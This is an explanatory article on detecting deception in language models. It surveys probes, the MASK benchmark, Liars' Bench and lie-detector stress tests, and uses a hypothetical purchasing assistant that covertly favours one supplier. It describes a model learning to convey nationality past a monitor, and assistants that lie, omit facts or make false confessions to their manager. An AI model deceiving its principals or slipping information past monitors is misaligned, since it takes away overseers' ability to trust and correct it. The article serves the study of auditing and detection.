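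It is rarely possible to tell from a single act of deception whether it is conditioned or tactical. For example, Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned to convey nationality without the monitor noticing, or acquired a reflex of writing critically about some nationalities. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think the reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle the question.

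The auditor can adapt the archive test for goals by varying what the manager knows. Suppose the instructions require every summary to list all discounts, and the assistant keeps leaving out B's. If it starts including the discount when the auditor tells it that the manager has already read B's offer, the omission was probably tactical. A habitual omission misleads the manager just as badly, but it doesn't require the assistant to have any belief about what the manager thinks.

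### What a detector could find inside a model

A detector trained on some cases of deception will work on new cases only if they share something with the training cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe four ways the cases might be related.

In the first, the model writes out its intention to deceive. They think this is mostly true of current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without written reasoning. An auditor can find the deception by reading the model's reasoning. But a detector developed on such cases may recognise only deception that the model puts into words.

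In the second, the model has a feature that is active whenever it lies or deceives. A probe could detect this feature whether it helps to produce the lie or is a by-product, such as one that distinguishes true statements from false ones regardless of who makes them.

The third is a thought experiment in which the model is a table that stores an answer to every possible input. Some answers would look like strategic deception, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the honest ones. An auditor who knew the right answer could still catch a false one.

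In the fourth, tacit representation, the model has no feature for deception, just as AlphaZero may have no feature for its reasons for a move. A probe trained on some instances of deception might then miss the rest.

Smith had developed this last possibility with Eleni Angelou in 2025. They argued that strategic deception belongs to a description of a model in terms of beliefs and aims, and that such a description need not match the model's mechanism part by part. Sometimes the two do match. Researchers have found a direction that reliably triggers refusals, so the statement that a model has decided to refuse corresponds to something they can measure. But deception might be made up of several simpler states, such as a model of what the user believes and a model of the system itself. A model might also have three overlapping representations of one fact and use different ones depending on how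 a question is worded. In the hardest case, no part smaller than the whole network corresponds to the deception. Angelou and Smith compare this to Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who has seen every part of a campus and asks where the university is, not realising that the university is the way those parts are organised.

A critic replied that researchers can make progress on particular states, as they did with refusal, without first having a general theory of how beliefs and aims relate to mechanisms. Smith largely agreed, and added that a supervised probe might not need such a theory, only labelled examples and some difference between the activations for lies and for honest statements. This is a good answer to the view that lie detectors are impossible in principle. But somebody still has to label the examples, which means deciding what the model believed in each one. And an auditor who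 doesn't know what the probe is detecting has to test it to learn whether it works on a new kind of lie.

### Contradiction of an elicited belief

*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that about 25 researchers who met in February 2026 agreed that anyone proposing a deception detector must specify exactly what it should detect. Researchers have so far chosen different targets.

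Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, look for contradictions between what a model says under pressure and what it says in neutral conditions. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. **Apply pressure.** The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement.
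2. **Elicit the belief.** The researchers ask the model about the same proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions.
3. **Compare.** A second model works out which answer each response implies. If the neutral answers agree with one another and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the example counts as a lie.

If the model's neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers record that it has no belief and don't count its statement as a lie. They don't count evasive answers as lies either. By this measure, lie rates among ten leading models of early 2025 ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, which shows why a test of honesty has to compare statements with beliefs as well as with facts.

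The auditor could use this method on the reasons the assistant gives. If the assistant tells the manager that A delivered 98% of orders on time, but consistently says 88% when someone asks outside a tender, it has contradicted its elicited belief. The method is less suited to the recommendation itself, because "A is the best choice" is partly a matter of opinion, and Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude opinions. They also exclude lies of omission, so the assistant's failure to mention B's discount would not count as a lie.

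The method also assumes that the model keeps the same belief under pressure, but the pressure prompt may change the belief or start a role-play. Hopkins and colleagues used a similar comparison to collect lies, then had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information about each case. The review changed about 25% of the labels.

### Deceptive activity

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect deceptive activity, whether or not the model's words are true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes how the probe works. The training data pair factual statements with an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The model processes each statement without its last few words, and the probe learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. After training, an answer's score is the average of the probe's scores for its tokens.

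Because the contrast is in the instructions, such a probe might respond to a true but misleading sentence that a truth direction would not flag, which would make it useful for detecting omissions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold, the share caught in a test with role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%.

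The probe might also have learned to recognise the instruction, or something else that usually accompanies deception. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, checked eight earlier probes for such mistakes. They had models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, even if the character would believe the answer, because a user receives the same falsehood either way.

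They first scored each answer after the prompt that produced it. They then scored true and false answers after the same character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed which answers were true. In a third test, they asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]". The table shows how often each probe ranked a true answer above a false one in Llama 3.3 70B, where guessing would give 50%.

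| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or deceptive (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 86% | 44% | 17% |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 90% | 33% | 14% |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 91% | 90% | 3% |
| Facts, including cases where the instructions demand a false answer (von Klinski and colleagues) | 98% | 98% | 100% |

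Scores drop in the first row partly because the detector and the test have different targets. When both answers follow the same character's prompt, a detector of deceptive activity would be expected to score them similarly. That doesn't explain the brackets result, because a correct sum in round brackets isn't deceptive. In that test, the earlier probes seem to have responded to disobedience. If an auditor used one on the purchasing assistant, the probe might flag the assistant for ignoring the company's template but miss a lie that followed the template.

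The last probe did well partly because its training examples separated truth from obedience, which is what the brackets test checks. The probe may still rely on something nobody has tested. In another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the brackets test and two similar tests, but ranked only 17% of pairs correctly when both answers followed the character's prompt.

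### Different kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues compiled Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that differ in the reason for lying and the subject of the belief. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on Mistral Small 3.1 in four of the collection's settings. The third column below gives the results for a linear probe trained on other examples. The last column gives the results for a probe trained on half the examples from the same setting and tested on the other half. This probe used activations from after the model was asked whether its answer had been deceptive.

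| Setting | The lie | Probe trained on other examples | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claims a false identity, such as being human | 76% | 100% |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | 40% | 100% |
| Harm pressure, choice | Gives a wrong answer to a user with a harmful aim | 64% | 75% |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 14% | 94% |

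The last column shows that something in the activations usually distinguishes lies from honest answers within a setting. The third column suggests that this signal differs between settings. A result of 14% means that the probe usually scored false denials as more honest than true answers, which is much worse than guessing. Perhaps this is because a model that declines to help with something dangerous resembles the honest assistant in the training examples. Some of the labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B in the choice setting, and it disagreed with the key in 34% of cases labelled as lies.

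Training on more kinds of lie has not solved the problem. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. The share of correctly ranked pairs rose from 60% to 95% on the kinds of lie included in training. It stayed at 70 to 75% on other kinds, barely better than asking the models without fine-tuning. Training on false claims of being unable to read ASCII art helped to detect deliberately bad chess moves, since both involve pretending to be incapable, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned what particular lies look like rather than a general mark of lying.

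A detector can also score poorly because the model wasn't lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore built 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One reasons that the user is female, chooses feminine forms when translating into French, and denies knowing the user's gender.

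Cooney and colleagues compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe for deceptive activity scored 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but only 0.52 on lies from the trained models. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, scoring 0.82, partly because the test models were selected for reasoning that reveals the belief. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might still help alongside other auditing tools.

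### What a good detector would miss

Suppose the purchasing assistant makes 10,000 recommendations and favours A without good reason in 600 of them. In 90 of those 600, it supports its choice with a false statement that it believes to be false. In the other 510 it tells no lies. It may dwell on A's strengths, leave something out, or simply choose A. A detector that catches 95% of lies would find

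0.95 × 90 ≈ 86 biased recommendations

86 ÷ 600 ≈ 14% of all biased recommendations

A perfect detector would find 90, or 15%. One that caught 73.2% of lies would find about 66, or 11%. Improving the detector makes little difference here because most of the bias involves no lie.

If the detector also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,910 recommendations without lies, it produces about 99 false alarms, so fewer than half of its roughly 185 alarms are correct.

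How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants. If checking the alarms confirmed 86 lies, all in A's favour, the auditor would have strong evidence of a commitment to A, but a manager who wanted to correct the 600 biased recommendations would still have to find the other 514. If the assistant has only a tilt, it may favour A 600 times without lying once. The detector would then produce only false alarms, about 100 of them, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the assistant was impartial.

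### Turning silence into a statement

The auditor can give a lie detector more statements to score by asking questions. If a summary leaves out B's discount, the auditor can ask, "Did B offer a discount?" If the assistant says no, the auditor can check that answer against the tender, and the detector can score it. If it says yes, the auditor has confirmed the omission without a detector, but still doesn't know the reason for it. Participants at the FAR.AI workshop rated this approach among the most promising for evaluating lie detectors. They suggested asking a model about the motives for a suspicious action and applying the detector to its answers.

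Models can sometimes report their own lies. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether its last answer had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie, and its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. Hopkins and colleagues found that the larger model Qwen3-235B, when asked simple questions, ranked lies above honest answers 98 to 99% of the time.

In many of these cases, the model contradicted a fact it could state correctly elsewhere. It is harder for a model to report why it made a choice. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model that a star marks the right answer. The model then chose a wrong answer with a star and explained the choice by the content of the question, without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled this a lie but acknowledge that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the fact that the star mattered. If so,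 the model is inventing a plausible reason, not hiding the real one.

The purchasing assistant could be in the same position. Suppose the auditor asks after every recommendation whether anything besides price, quality and delivery affected it. If the assistant knows in all 600 biased cases that it favoured A, and denies it each time, a detector that catches 95% of lies would find 570 of them. If the assistant has no belief about whether it favours A, its denials are false but sincere, so there are no lies for the detector to catch. The auditor is therefore safer asking about the offers than about the assistant, because the assistant has read the offers but may never have represented its own tendency.

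The auditor should also check any confession, because a model may confess to behaviours it doesn't have. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, and it confessed to them in 17.5 to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. The auditor should therefore ask the assistant whether it favours C, which it doesn't. If it says yes about as often as it does for A, its confession about A is no evidence that it favours A.

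The auditor could also give the assistant grounds for a belief about itself by showing it the matched tenders in which it chose A 68 times out of 100. If the assistant appears to accept the figures and later tells a manager that it has never favoured A, that denial may be a lie that a lie detector could detect. The result would not show that the assistant knew it favoured A before it saw the figures.

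### Matching the target to the commitment

The auditor doesn't know in advance which form the commitment takes, so a search should cover more than one target.

| Form of the commitment | Suitable target | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about A that the assistant hides | Contradiction between its statement and its neutral answers | It hides the belief in neutral conditions too, or the prompt has changed the belief |
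| Mistaken belief about A that it states openly | Disagreement between its statement and A's delivery record | A lie detector stays silent because the statement is sincere |
| Goal that A wins, pursued by lying | Statements it believes to be false | The detector has learned other kinds of lie, or responds to disobedience |
| Plan to mislead the manager with true statements | Deceptive activity, and its answers about what it left out | The probe responds to instructions, and an honest answer doesn't reveal the motive |
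| Tilt towards A with no belief about it | Choices in matched tenders, and a common cause behind them | Its denials are sincere, so a lie detector finds nothing |
| Trait, such as a taste for famous names | Conduct across many tasks, and activity along the trait's direction | The direction predicts conduct in some tasks and not in others |
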